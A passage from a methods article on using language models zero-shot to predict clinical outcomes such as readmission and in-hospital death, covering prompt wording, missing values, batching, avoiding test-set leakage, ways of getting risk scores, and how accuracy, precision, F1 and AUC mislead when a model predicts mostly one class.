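The better prompt omits the readmission rate. The rate would be the same in every patient's prompt, so it would not help the model distinguish patients who will return from those who won't. Including it would probably mainly shift the label bias b. This might make predictions more realistic if the model predicts readmission for most patients, since it has no other source for the rate. But a model that already favours "not readmitted" might give that answer for everyone if the prompt states that only 15% of patients come back.

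Stating the prevalence in the prompt could have a large effect on the model's answers. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, asked Qwen3-8B for the risk that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours, and included an earlier risk estimate in the prompt. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's answer by an average of 26 percentage points, with identical clinical evidence. The average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.59 when the earlier estimate pointed the wrong way and 0.33 when it pointed the right way. These estimates were for individual patients. A model might give less weight to a hospital-wide rate, but that would need to be tested. If a researcher states the prevalence, the figure should come from an earlier year or a published source, not from the test patients.

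Telling the model how bad each type of error is is a way of asking for a different threshold. If missing a readmission is four times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to flag patients with a risk of 20% or more, because at 20% the expected harm is the same either way (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). The prompt could include this reasoning, but the model would then have to estimate the risk, apply the threshold and give only a letter. A wrong letter wouldn't show which step had failed. Recording a score and applying the threshold afterwards keeps the two steps separate.

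### How to write out the record

Laboratory values are a poor input without units and reference ranges. The same protein level is 73 in grams per litre and 7.3 in grams per decilitre, and GPT-4 misread normal results as abnormal when Zhu and colleagues left the units out of the prompt. In 247 intensive-care patients, 31 of whom died, adding units and reference ranges raised the AUC for death in hospital from 0.63 to 0.71. The share of answers from which they could not extract a prediction fell from 76% to 9%. Among 217 COVID-19 patients in Wuhan, the AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.88. Some of the improvement may reflect the greater number of usable answers. Listing all the values of one test together worked slightly better than listing each visit separately, and it shortened the input by more than a third.

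Notes present a harder choice, since the researcher can supply the full text or a summary. *Aspect-Oriented Summarization for Psychiatric Short-Term Readmission Prediction* (Yoon, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using 23,978 discharge notes from four hospitals in one US academic health centre. The patients were aged 18 to 65 and had mood or psychotic disorders. Depending on the hospital, 22% to 34% of the notes came from stays that were followed by readmission within 30 days. Yoon and colleagues mainly aimed to train classifiers on summaries, but they also had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct predict readmission zero-shot on 4,909 test notes.

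The model received either the full note, which could run to 10,000 tokens, or a summary written by another model, Mistral 7B, which was typically about 300 tokens long. One summary described the hospital course, another listed risk factors for readmission, and a third gave a brief timeline of major events, including events before the admission. A final version joined all three.

Yoon and colleagues report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for each class separately. The two F1 scores and the number of notes are enough to recover the underlying counts. If TP and TN are the correct "yes" and "no" answers and E is the number of errors, then:

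- F1 for readmitted patients = 2TP / (2TP + E)
- F1 for patients not readmitted = 2TN / (2TN + E)
- TP + TN + E = number of test notes

The smallest hospital had 242 test notes, and the equations give these counts:

| Input | F1, not readmitted | F1, readmitted | Correct "no" | Correct "yes" | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full note | 0.75 | 0.27 | 134 | 17 | 91 |
| Hospital course | 0.51 | 0.40 | 69 | 43 | 130 |
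| Risk factors | 0.25 | 0.49 | 24 | 71 | 147 |
| Timeline | 0.05 | 0.47 | 4 | 74 | 164 |
| All three summaries | 0.13 | 0.47 | 12 | 70 | 160 |

For the same patients and the same model, switching from the full note to the timeline raised the number of "yes" answers from at most 51 of 242 to at least 204.

The timeline gave the higher F1 for readmitted patients, 0.474, but a constant "yes" would score at least 0.468. The timeline run found 74 readmissions, so at least 74 of these patients were readmitted, which sets that minimum. The other three hospitals showed the same pattern more weakly, with the timeline raising F1 for readmitted patients and lowering it for the rest.

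Yoon and colleagues collected only yes-or-no answers and so could not calculate an AUC. It is therefore unclear whether the timeline lost useful information or just made the model answer "yes" more often. Even classifiers they trained on the full notes had AUCs of only 0.54 to 0.59. When the signal is that weak, a modest change in label bias can change most of the answers. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the model gave the wrong proportion of "yes" answers because it had never learned how common readmission was. That may explain why the rates were wrong, but not why the timeline raised them. Perhaps a timeline of a psychiatric illness consists largely of crises and admissions, which makes another admission look likely.

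Kabir and Munira (2027), in *From Many to Meaningful*, shortened the record differently, by giving models fewer facts. They tested whether four models could detect which patients already had chronic kidney disease, not forecast who would develop it. The data came from a community survey of 284 people in Bangladesh, 400 hospital patients in India and 56 patients in the United Arab Emirates. They left out the tests that define the disease, such as creatinine, and compared giving the models all the remaining facts with giving them a smaller selection.

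In the Indian data, the selection raised Mistral 7B's balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, from 0.53 to 0.81, according to the paper's text. The results table gives 0.85 instead, and 0.81 matches the average F1 of the two classes. By either figure, the model improved from little better than a constant answer to a useful classifier. Its AUC was already 0.82 with all the facts, so much of the original problem was the threshold.

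Llama 3 8B is a more extreme case. With all the facts, it had an AUC of 0.92 in the Indian data but a balanced accuracy of 50.2%, which fits a model that found just one of the 250 people with the disease. The shorter list raised its balanced accuracy to 0.76 and lowered its AUC to 0.85. The labels improved while the ranking got worse, and a new threshold on the original scores would probably have worked better than removing facts. (In the Emirati data, where everyone had the disease, Llama 3 missed all 56 patients with either list. Mistral's perfect score there, with all the facts, is no better than a constant "yes".)

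Removing facts unrelated to the outcome is easier to defend. *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026) found that adding clinically irrelevant details to a record shifted models' hospitalisation risk scores in nearly all settings, and that a few such details were enough. But the researcher has to decide what counts as irrelevant before looking at results, and must treat every patient's record the same way. If some patients have full notes and others have timelines, differences in format could look like differences in risk.

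### How to describe missing values

A missing test can be informative, since doctors order some tests only when they are worried. Kobayashi and colleagues found that a logistic regression predicted in-hospital death among their coronary-care patients better when its inputs included which tests were missing. They then tried four prompts to see how to convey the same information to a language model. One left missing tests out, and another marked them "Not measured". The other two kept those labels and added an instruction, either a vague request to consider what missing tests might mean or an explicit one to use "the absence of measurements as a protective signal".

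The table shows the log-loss for 500 patients, where lower is better:

| Qwen3 model | Left out | "Not measured" | Vague instruction | Explicit instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 1.07 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 8B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 14B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 32B | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.49 |

The label "Not measured" made little difference. The vague instruction raised the larger models' risk estimates but mostly lowered those of the smaller models. The explicit instruction helped every model, including Google's Gemma 3 27B and its medical version, MedGemma.

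The explicit instruction to treat missing tests as good news may have helped just by lowering the models' risk estimates for most patients. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the models had learned to interpret missing tests. Log-loss got worse when the models raised their estimates and better when they lowered them, so they were probably overestimating risk from the start. Lower estimates could therefore help even if a model ignored which tests were missing. Kobayashi and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation, because the instruction tended to help the same patients for whom the logistic regression had benefited from the missing-test information.

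For readmission, the safest choice is to mark missing tests and explain what the label means, without telling the model what to infer from it. Such an instruction would be wrong in a hospital where tests are missing because the laboratory closes at weekends. A vague request to think about missing data is also risky, because the researcher can't predict which way it will shift the model's predictions.

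Another option is to fill the gap with the patient's last known value. In Zhu and colleagues' Wuhan data, doing this instead of writing "nan" raised AUC from 0.62 to 0.74, but it made little difference in their intensive-care data (0.61 and 0.63). Carrying a value forward also hides how old it is, so the prompt should give its date.

### One patient per request or many

Putting several patients in one request saves money, and for short texts it seems to reduce accuracy very little. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, had eight models classify 3,962 tweets in batches of different sizes. With batches of up to 100 tweets, six models stayed within two percentage points of their accuracy when classifying one tweet at a time. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) found that some larger batch size was more accurate than one text at a time in more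 than half of its configurations, although accuracy dropped noticeably at 1,000 texts per request.

Discharge summaries are harder to batch because they are long. The typical summary in Zhan and colleagues' cohorts had around 3,000 tokens, so a batch of 20 would contain about 60,000. Batching can also make a patient's label depend on who else is in the batch, since the model may compare the patients or try to produce a plausible mix of answers. Accuracy figures don't capture this problem. It could also hide one-class prediction, if a model that would answer "no" for each patient separately picks out the two sickest of every 20. Batching also doesn't suit a hospital that wants a prediction as each patient leaves, because it would have only one summary to classify at a time.

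One patient per request is therefore the better default. If that costs too much, a sensible way to compare prompts is to follow *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2026), which shuffled the items, divided them into batches of 20 and used the same batches in the same order for both of its batch conditions. A researcher should also reshuffle the patients at least once and count how many labels change.

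### Tuning the prompt without using the test patients

If researchers try 20 prompt wordings on the test patients and keep the one with the best score, they have used those patients' outcomes to choose the prompt. That is a form of training, even though the model's weights haven't changed and the prompt contains no examples. The result is no longer zero-shot, and the score is likely to be higher than the prompt would get on new patients.

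The size of the problem depends on the sample. Suppose ten wordings are all 70% accurate in the long run, and a researcher tests each on 100 patients. Chance alone gives each result a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. If the results were independent, the best of the ten would average about 77%. In practice the wordings are tested on the same patients and make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation is smaller but still present.

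Outcomes can also influence a prompt through the choice of which facts to include. Kabir and Munira chose their shorter list of facts using earlier machine-learning work that had used the diagnoses of participants in the Bangladeshi survey, and then tested the list on the same survey. Qwen3 8B's rise in balanced accuracy from 0.62 to 0.78 on that survey is therefore not a clean zero-shot result. The Indian data are a fairer test of the list because they weren't used to choose it. But Kabir and Munira also refined the wording of their prompt "through empirical validation" without specifying which patients they used, so some doubt remains about the results on all three datasets.

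The remedy is to divide the patients into development and test sets before writing the first prompt. All records from one person should go into the same set, as in Yoon and colleagues' study, because two stays by one patient are not independent. The researcher can then experiment on the development patients, write down the final prompts and the analysis, and only then run them on the test patients. Zhan and colleagues kept 40% of each cohort for testing and fixed their analysis plan before comparing the model's test scores with the outcomes. They reported that they had chosen some comparisons after seeing development results, which is an appropriate use of a development set.

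Even when a prompt was tuned on separate patients, its description should say so, for example "zero-shot prompt, wording selected on 300 labelled patients". A hospital that copies the prompt but has no labelled patients of its own may not get the same result.

Researchers should run the final test with several wordings, not just the one that performed best. They should choose these wordings before seeing any test results, and each should be one that a competent colleague might have written. Huang combined two directions of the question, two ways of assigning the answer labels and two printed orders, which makes eight versions. For readmission, the two directions are asking whether the patient will return to hospital and asking whether the patient will stay out.

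The paper should state which wording the researcher chose in advance for the main result, and report the predicted-positive rate, recall, specificity and, where scores exist, AUC for every wording. The lowest and highest values are more useful than an average because a hospital will use only one wording. If AUC barely changes while the predicted-positive rate ranges from 10% to 70%, the wording is mainly shifting the threshold. If AUC also varies widely, the model uses the record less well with some wordings.

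## Getting a risk score from the model instead of a bare label

A bare label discards the order of risk: patients with a 1%, a 20% and a 45% probability of "yes" all get the label "no". A nurse with time to telephone only one of them needs that order, and so does a researcher who wants to move the threshold. (An AUC calculated from identical labels is always 0.5.)

There are four main ways to get a score:

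| Score | Method | Access needed | Requests per patient | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Compare the probabilities of the two answer words | Token probabilities | 1 | Often extreme and poorly calibrated |
| Stated probability | Ask for a number | Text only | 1 | Few distinct values, many ties |
| Repeated samples | Ask many times and count the "yes" answers | Text only | 10 or more | Expensive, and coarse unless there are many samples |
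| Paired comparisons | Ask which of two patients is more likely to have the outcome | Text only | About 5 to 10, with two records in each | Gives an order but no absolute risk |

### The probability of the answer word

A model's token probabilities come from numbers called logits, one for each token in its vocabulary, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. Applied to the two answers alone, it gives:

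score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Here z_yes and z_no are the logits of the two answers. If they are 2 and 3, the score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 20.09), or 0.27, and the label would be "no". Zhan and colleagues calculated the same score from the two answer probabilities. The results match because the terms for the rest of the vocabulary cancel out.

The probability the model gives to tokens other than "yes" and "no" is also worth checking. If "yes" has a probability of 1% and "no" has 3%, the score is 0.25, but the model was almost certain to write something else. Such a score may be a poor measure of the patient's risk, and the prompt probably needs a clearer answer format.

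The researcher also has to read the score at the token position where the model gives its answer. Even though Zhan and colleagues supplied the opening words of the reply, Qwen3-8B always wrote a quotation mark or a formatting symbol before POSITIVE or NEGATIVE. They therefore used the first position where one of the two answers was the most probable token. To include spelling variants, they added up the probabilities of all tokens that began with POS, and likewise NEG, after removing spaces, quotation marks and asterisks. With these rules they could score every Qwen3-8B response.

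This is the cheapest method, since it needs one request and a few output tokens, but the token probabilities are not always available. Anyone who runs an open model can read its logits. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) points out that commercial services may return only a limited number of token probabilities or none. If the list is short and "no" has nearly all the probability, "yes" may be left out, and all such patients are tied at a score of zero.

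Token probabilities can rank patients well and still be far from the patients' true risks. In *MedJev*, zero-shot Qwen3.5-9B had an AUC of 0.899 for death in hospital but an expected calibration error of 0.43. This error is the average gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in groups of patients with similar predicted risks, weighted by group size. Only 2.6% of the patients died, so an error that large must come from predictions that were much too high.

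A low calibration error can be just as misleading. The smaller Qwen3.5-2B had an error of 0.02 on the same task, but its AUC was 0.711. Because so few patients died, giving every patient a score of zero would have produced an error of 0.026.

Researchers should save these scores unrounded, preferably as log-odds. In Zhan and colleagues' cohorts, the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy were 0.998 or above. Rounding to two decimal places would have turned both 0.998 and 0.9999 into 1.00.

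### A probability stated in words

The researcher can instead ask the model for a number, such as the percentage chance that the patient will die within 90 days. This works with any model that returns text, including one that reasons before answering. Merdjanovska and colleagues report that this costs 1.7 times as much as asking for a bare label.

The prompt has to define what the number means. A "no" with 90% confidence implies a 10% risk, so a researcher who records 90% as the risk ranks the safest patients as the highest risk. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* addressed this by defining "confidence" in the prompt as the probability of the condition occurring, with 0.85 as an example of high risk and 0.12 as an example of low risk.

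A bigger problem is that models use very few numbers. Asked for confidence from 0 to 100 on general test questions, the six models in *Rescaling confidence* (2026) used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three favourites covered more than 78% of its answers. Jang and colleagues found the same habit in predictions of death for 3,228 intensive-care patients, made without written reasoning:

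| Model | Score | Distinct values | Share of patients with the seven commonest values |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Stated | 55 | 75.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Token | 1,375 | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | Stated | 37 | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | Token | 137 | 14.0% |

gpt-oss-120b stated its most common risk score for 37% of the patients, or about 1,200 people. Any threshold puts all of them on the same side, so a hospital that could follow up 300 patients might have to choose between flagging far too few and far too many.

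Merdjanovska and colleagues suggest computing finer scores, when token probabilities are available, by averaging over the digits the model could have written instead of using only the ones it wrote. Suppose a model writes "20", but its probabilities for the first digit are 60% for 2, 30% for 1 and 10% for 3. The average first digit is 1.8, which contributes 18 to the score. If the second digit has an 80% probability of being 0 and a 20% probability of being 5, its average is 1, so the score is 19.

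Averaging raised the number of distinct scores that Qwen3-32B gave on four general text-classification tasks from at most 12 per task to at least 630. The AUC for telling its correct answers from its wrong ones rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. The finer scores mainly allowed a better choice of thresholds. On film reviews, for example, a user who wanted 98% accuracy had to discard 39.7% of answers with the plain stated scores but only 28.1% with the averaged ones.

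### Token probabilities compared with stated ones in medicine

The largest medical comparison of stated probabilities and token probabilities favours token probabilities. In *Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models*, Gu, Desai and colleagues (2024) tested six open models on five datasets. They reduced each question to two options, A and B, and asked the model for its choice, the probability that the choice was correct and an explanation. They then compared the stated probability with the token probability of the chosen letter.

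The token probability had a higher AUC than the stated probability in 29 of 30 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 0.08. In some responses, the stated probability was below 50% for the answer the model had chosen. The gap between the two scores was generally larger for small models.

Gu and colleagues also varied how often A was the correct answer, from 90% of questions down to 5%. They compared the scores by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision across all levels of recall. An uninformative score has an AUPRC roughly equal to the prevalence. For most models, the advantage of token probabilities grew as A became rarer, which matters for rare outcomes such as death.

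But none of the five datasets involved a forecast. Four consisted of medical exam questions, and the fifth required extracting facts from patients' notes, such as marital status or tobacco use. Token probabilities do not always outperform stated probabilities outside medicine either. On Merdjanovska and colleagues' four tasks, token probabilities had an AUC of 0.623, compared with 0.661 for stated probabilities.

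Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tested both scores on a task closer to clinical prediction. They gave Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B the vital signs, laboratory results and ages of 660 hospital patients and asked whether each patient had sepsis, an abnormal heart rhythm or heart failure. Both scores performed at about chance, with a mean AUC of 0.499 for token probabilities and 0.509 for stated probabilities. A conventional model trained on the same data did better on all three diagnoses.

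The token scores in that study all fell between 0.323 and 0.337. A calculation error might explain why two very different models produced such a narrow range, but it would not explain why the stated probabilities were equally uninformative.

For forecasts, the best-supported advantage of token probabilities is that they produce fewer ties. It is less certain that they also rank patients better. A researcher with access to both kinds of score can easily collect them on the development patients and compare their AUCs.

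### The share of repeated samples that say "yes"

If a service returns only text, the researcher can send the same prompt many times and use the share of "yes" answers as the score. The sampling temperature, a setting that controls randomness, has to be above zero, or the answers will be nearly identical. At a temperature of 1, the share approaches the token probability as the number of samples grows. Lower temperatures shift the share toward the more likely answer, so at 0.7, a 27% chance of "yes" becomes about 19%.

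A score based on ten samples can take only 11 values, and it varies by chance. If the true probability of "yes" is 30%, the share of "yes" answers in ten samples has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Jang and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b needed about 30 samples per patient before this score had a higher AUPRC than a single stated probability.

Sampling is least useful when a model almost always answers "no". Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.1% for one patient and 2% for another. In 30 samples, the first patient has a 97% chance of getting no "yes" at all and the second has a 55% chance, so both will often score zero although their token probabilities differ by a factor of 20.

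Coarse scores can also make a method look better than it is. Merdjanovska and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of uncertain answers discarded and measured the area under the curve. When they joined the points with sloping lines, four-sample scores ranked first among five methods, with an area of 0.808. But sloping lines are appropriate only if the user can choose thresholds between the points, and four samples provide none. When they used steps instead, the area fell to 0.683 and the method ranked last.

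Another option is to ask the model for a probability several times and average the answers. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* did this with 50 samples per patient from MedGemma-27B. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests, averaging four stated probabilities raised AUC from 0.661 to 0.678 but cost 6.8 times as much as asking for a bare label.

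### When the model reasons before answering

A token probability is harder to interpret when the model writes out its reasoning first. Jang and colleagues showed this in a preliminary study for TRIAGE, using the same 3,228 patients from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. They had gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-14B predict whether patients would die in hospital, either directly or after reasoning, and measured confidence as the larger of the two answer probabilities.

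The models' confidence ranged between 0.5 and 1 when they answered directly, but moved close to 1 after reasoning. For gpt-oss-120b, the lowest confidence for any patient after reasoning was 0.9998. Jang and colleagues call this "risk polarization".

One cause is that the model often states a verdict, such as that the patient is likely to die, just before it answers. Jang and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to identify these verdicts and found them in 71.7% of gpt-oss-120b's rationales and 44.1% of Qwen3-14B's. The next token then mostly repeats the verdict. If three in ten of a patient's possible rationales end by predicting death, the average score across rationales is about 0.3, but the score after any single rationale will be close to 0 or 1, depending on which rationale the model happens to generate.

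Closing verdicts cannot fully explain gpt-oss-120b's high confidence. More than a quarter of its rationales had no closing verdict, and its confidence was still at least 0.9998 for all of them. Jang and colleagues also blame one-sided reasoning. In an example from another dataset, gpt-oss-120b reasoned about the same patient ten times. In one rationale it listed only signs of deterioration and predicted death, while in another it listed only signs of recovery and predicted survival.

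To test this explanation, they added one sentence to the prompt: "Weigh the evidence for survival and for in-hospital death, then decide." They used the share of ten samples that predicted death as the score:

| Model | Instruction | AUC (%) | AUPRC (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Standard | 76.0 | 28.8 | 0.236 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Weigh both outcomes | 75.5 | 30.3 | 0.205 |
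| Qwen3-14B | Standard | 69.3 | 19.0 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-14B | Weigh both outcomes | 70.8 | 20.1 | 0.575 |

The instruction helped a little, but these results are weak evidence that one-sided reasoning was the problem. About 13% of patients in the dataset died, so calibration errors this large mean both models predicted death too often. Any instruction that made them predict it less often could have lowered the error, whether or not it made their reasoning less one-sided. Qwen3-14B's predictions remained badly calibrated even with the instruction.

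TRIAGE trains a small model, Qwen3-4B, to reason in a fixed format. The model writes one rationale for survival and one for death, in either order, then a heading for the final decision, and then a single token, 0 or 1. It writes no summary or verdict before that token. A softmax over the logits for 0 and 1 gives the risk score.

In the first stage of training, Qwen3-4B learns from example rationales written by a stronger model. The stronger model assumes each outcome in turn and lists only the evidence in the record that supports it, leaving the rationale blank if there is none. Each example ends with the patient's true outcome. In the second stage, Qwen3-4B writes its own rationales, and reinforcement learning rewards those that lead to higher scores for patients who died than for patients who survived. Qwen3-4B also continues to train on the correct final token.

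On MIMIC-III, the trained model had an AUPRC of 54.1% and a calibration error of 0.032. Zero-shot gpt-oss-120b, scored by its stated probabilities, had 31.0% and 0.244. Most of the improvement probably comes from training on patients with known outcomes, not from the two rationales. On another intensive-care dataset, P12, Jang and colleagues compared several versions of the 4B model after only the first stage of training:

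| Version | AUC (%) | AUPRC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 69.7 | 26.7 |
| Trained to give only the answer | 86.4 | 53.4 |
| Trained with a rationale for the true outcome | 83.8 | 43.1 |
| Trained with a rationale for each outcome | 86.9 | 56.4 |

Reasoning about both outcomes was clearly better than reasoning about one, but only slightly better than no reasoning. The second training stage accounted for most of the improvement in calibration, lowering the average error across five datasets from 0.180 to 0.038.

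TRIAGE is therefore not a zero-shot method. A researcher could copy its format in a prompt, but these results don't show how well that would work without the training. If the goal is a score and not an explanation, it is simpler to have the model answer directly and read the token probability.

### Comparing patients in pairs

In *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*, Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025) wanted a score that required only text. They used one dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and another, CliniFact, that pairs claims about clinical trials with abstracts that may or may not support them.

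They first tried to change the balance between precision and recall by warning the model in the prompt that one type of error had worse consequences. A warning about false positives should have made the model more selective, and a warning about false negatives should have raised recall.

Warnings about false positives or false negatives are a poor substitute for a threshold. The warning about false positives lowered precision in three of the four combinations of model and dataset, including a drop from 87% to 76% for Llama-3.2-3B on the grammar task, and raised it only from 66% to 67% in the fourth. The warning about false negatives raised recall on the grammar task, from 55% to 66% for Llama and from 88% to 93% for GPT-4o-mini, but did not change either model's recall on CliniFact.

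The tournament method instead asks the model which of two items is more likely to belong to the positive class. For patients, it would work like this:

1. Give every patient a rating of about 1,000.
2. Pair up the patients and ask which one in each pair is more likely to have the outcome. That patient "wins".
3. Raise the winner's rating and lower the loser's.
4. Form new pairs and repeat for several rounds.
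5. Use the final ratings as scores.

The ratings follow the Elo system from chess. Before each match, the formula gives patient A's expected result against patient B:

expected result for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

new rating of A = old rating + 32 × (actual result − expected result)

The actual result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Here is a tournament with four patients, all of whom might have received the label "no":

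| Round | Results | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | A beats B, C beats D | 1,016 | 984 | 1,016 | 984 |
| 2 | A beats C, B beats D | 1,032 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 968 |
| 3 | A beats D, C beats B | 1,045 | 984 | 1,016 | 955 |

In the first round, each expected result is 0.5, so the winner gains 16 points. By the third round, A has an expected result of 0.59 against D, so A gains only 13 points for winning. D would have gained 19. If patients A and B later die, three of the four pairs of a death and a survivor are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75.

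Comparing patients in pairs can remove the label bias described earlier. If the model's log-odds for each patient are s + b, where b is the label bias, then b cancels and only the difference in s matters. The model also cannot answer "no" for everyone, because it has to choose one patient from each pair. It may still favour the patient listed first in the prompt, so the order should be random.

Yoon and colleagues report the following results:

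| Model | Dataset | F1, single answers | F1, tournament | AUC, tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Grammar | 0.671 | 0.866 | 0.831 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Grammar | 0.895 | 0.910 | 0.928 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | CliniFact | 0.502 | 0.667 | 0.852 |
| GPT-4o-mini | CliniFact | 0.701 | 0.753 | 0.883 |

(These figures come from the paper's tables. Its text presents some of the AUCs as F1 scores.)

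Llama's results on CliniFact are the most relevant to one-class prediction. Its precision, recall and accuracy imply that it judged about 76% of the claims to be supported, when only about 26% were. The tournament showed that Llama could still rank the claims well. However, the gains in F1 are somewhat overstated, because Yoon and colleagues used the correct answers to choose the best round and threshold. They also did not compare the tournament with token probabilities, which might have given the same ranking for much less money.

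AUC levelled off after 10 to 20 rounds. With 1,000 patients, 20 rounds take 10,000 requests, each containing two records, while comparing every pair would take 499,500. Yoon and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the pairs: at random, by matching items with similar ratings, and by matching items with the fewest links through earlier matches. Random pairing did surprisingly well. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry model, an alternative to Elo that estimates all the scores together from all the results. Earlier research cited in that paper found the model slightly better than counting wins when only some of the pairs had been compared.

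Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) tested paired comparisons on real patients, though without a tournament, in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*. They gave GPT-5-mini notes from 114,052 pairs of children and asked which child needed care more urgently. Its answers matched the triage staff's ratings in 73% of pairs. When one child was later admitted to hospital and the other went home, the model picked the admitted child 85% of the time, compared with 91% for the staff's ratings.

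That 85% would correspond to an AUC of 0.85 if the pairs had been chosen at random. But Narang and colleagues only paired children with different triage ratings, which probably left out many of the hardest comparisons.

The study also found a bias that comparisons do not cancel, because it depends on the patient. GPT-5-mini tended to pick the younger child as the more urgent case. When it compared an infant with an adolescent, it was right 89% of the time if the infant was more urgent, but only 52% of the time if the adolescent was.

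A tournament is also awkward to use on a ward. Its ratings rank patients by risk within a group but don't estimate any patient's actual risk, and a newly discharged patient has no rating. A hospital could compare each new patient with a fixed set of earlier patients, but every prediction would then require several requests, and the score would depend on which earlier patients the hospital chose.

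## What accuracy, precision, F1 and AUC show when one class is predicted

Studies usually summarize a model's labels or scores in a few figures, some of which are high even for a model that misses nearly every death. The table compares these figures for four classifiers on the earlier cohort of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom die within 90 days. One classifier always answers "no" and another always answers "yes". The cautious one is the model described at the start, which flags five patients, four of whom die. The useful one finds 70 of the 100 deaths and correctly answers "no" for 720 of the 900 survivors.

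| Measure | Formula | Always "no" | Cautious | Always "yes" | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | | 0 | 4 | 100 | 70 |
| False positives (FP) | | 0 | 1 | 900 | 180 |
| False negatives (FN) | | 100 | 96 | 0 | 30 |
| True negatives (TN) | | 900 | 899 | 0 | 720 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all patients | 0.900 | 0.903 | 0.100 | 0.790 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0 | 0.040 | 1 | 0.700 |
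| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 1 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.800 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.280 |
| F1 for deaths | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0 | 0.076 | 0.182 | 0.400 |
| F1 for survivors | 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0 | 0.873 |
| Macro-F1 | Plain average of the two F1 scores | 0.474 | 0.513 | 0.091 | 0.636 |
| Weighted F1 | Average weighted by class size | 0.853 | 0.862 | 0.018 | 0.825 |
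| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 0.500 | 0.519 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| Matthews correlation | Given below | undefined | 0.165 | undefined | 0.346 |

Accuracy puts the useful classifier third, behind two that find four deaths between them. The reason is clear when accuracy is written in terms of recall, specificity and the prevalence p:

accuracy = p × recall + (1 − p) × specificity

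When p is 10%, specificity counts nine times as much as recall toward accuracy. The useful classifier gains 7 percentage points of accuracy from the deaths it finds and loses 18 from its false alarms.

Always predicting the majority class can give higher accuracy than a much better model. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) constructed a test set of 10,000 people, 1% of whom had the condition. A screening model with 80% recall and 95% specificity had an accuracy of 0.949, while always answering "no" had an accuracy of 0.990.

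Other metrics mislead for particular classifiers. Specificity and weighted F1 make "always no" look excellent, and precision makes the cautious model look excellent. "Always yes" has perfect recall. The useful classifier's precision of 28% looks poor beside the cautious model's 80%, but a patient the useful classifier flags is nearly three times as likely to die as the average patient.

### High precision from a handful of flags

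Precision can be high when recall is near zero because it depends only on the patients the model flags. In odds form, the relationship is:

precision / (1 − precision) = [p / (1 − p)] × [recall / (1 − specificity)]

The cautious model flags 4% of the patients who die and 0.11% of those who survive, so patients who die are 36 times as likely to be flagged. The odds of death in the cohort are 1 to 9, so the odds among flagged patients are 36 to 9, or 4 to 1, which gives a precision of 80%. A model that flagged 40% of the patients who die and 1.1% of those who survive would have the same precision and correctly flag ten times as many patients.

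A precision based on five patients is also very uncertain. When four of five flags are correct, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, runs from 38% to 96%. If one of those four patients had survived, the precision would have been 60%.

When a classifier predicts no positive cases, its precision is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, but software may still report a number. In scikit-learn, a Python library that many researchers use, the default result is 0 with a warning, according to the reference page *sklearn.metrics.precision_score*. Baygin and colleagues tested version 1.9.1 and found that the zero_division setting could change the result to 1 or "not a number". The same classifier can therefore have a reported precision of 0%, 100% or no value.

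These rules also affect precision averaged over both classes. The "no" answers of the "always no" classifier have a precision of 0.90, so scikit-learn's default gives an average of 0.45. According to tidymodels' *class precision* (2025), the yardstick package for R instead leaves out any class that the model never predicted and issues a warning, so the average would be 0.90. A reader who sees only the published table cannot tell that this average leaves out the death class.

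### Why always answering "yes" beats a cautious classifier on F1

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a classifier always answers "yes", its recall is 1. Its precision equals the prevalence p, because everyone is flagged and a share p of them have the outcome. Substituting these values gives:

F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

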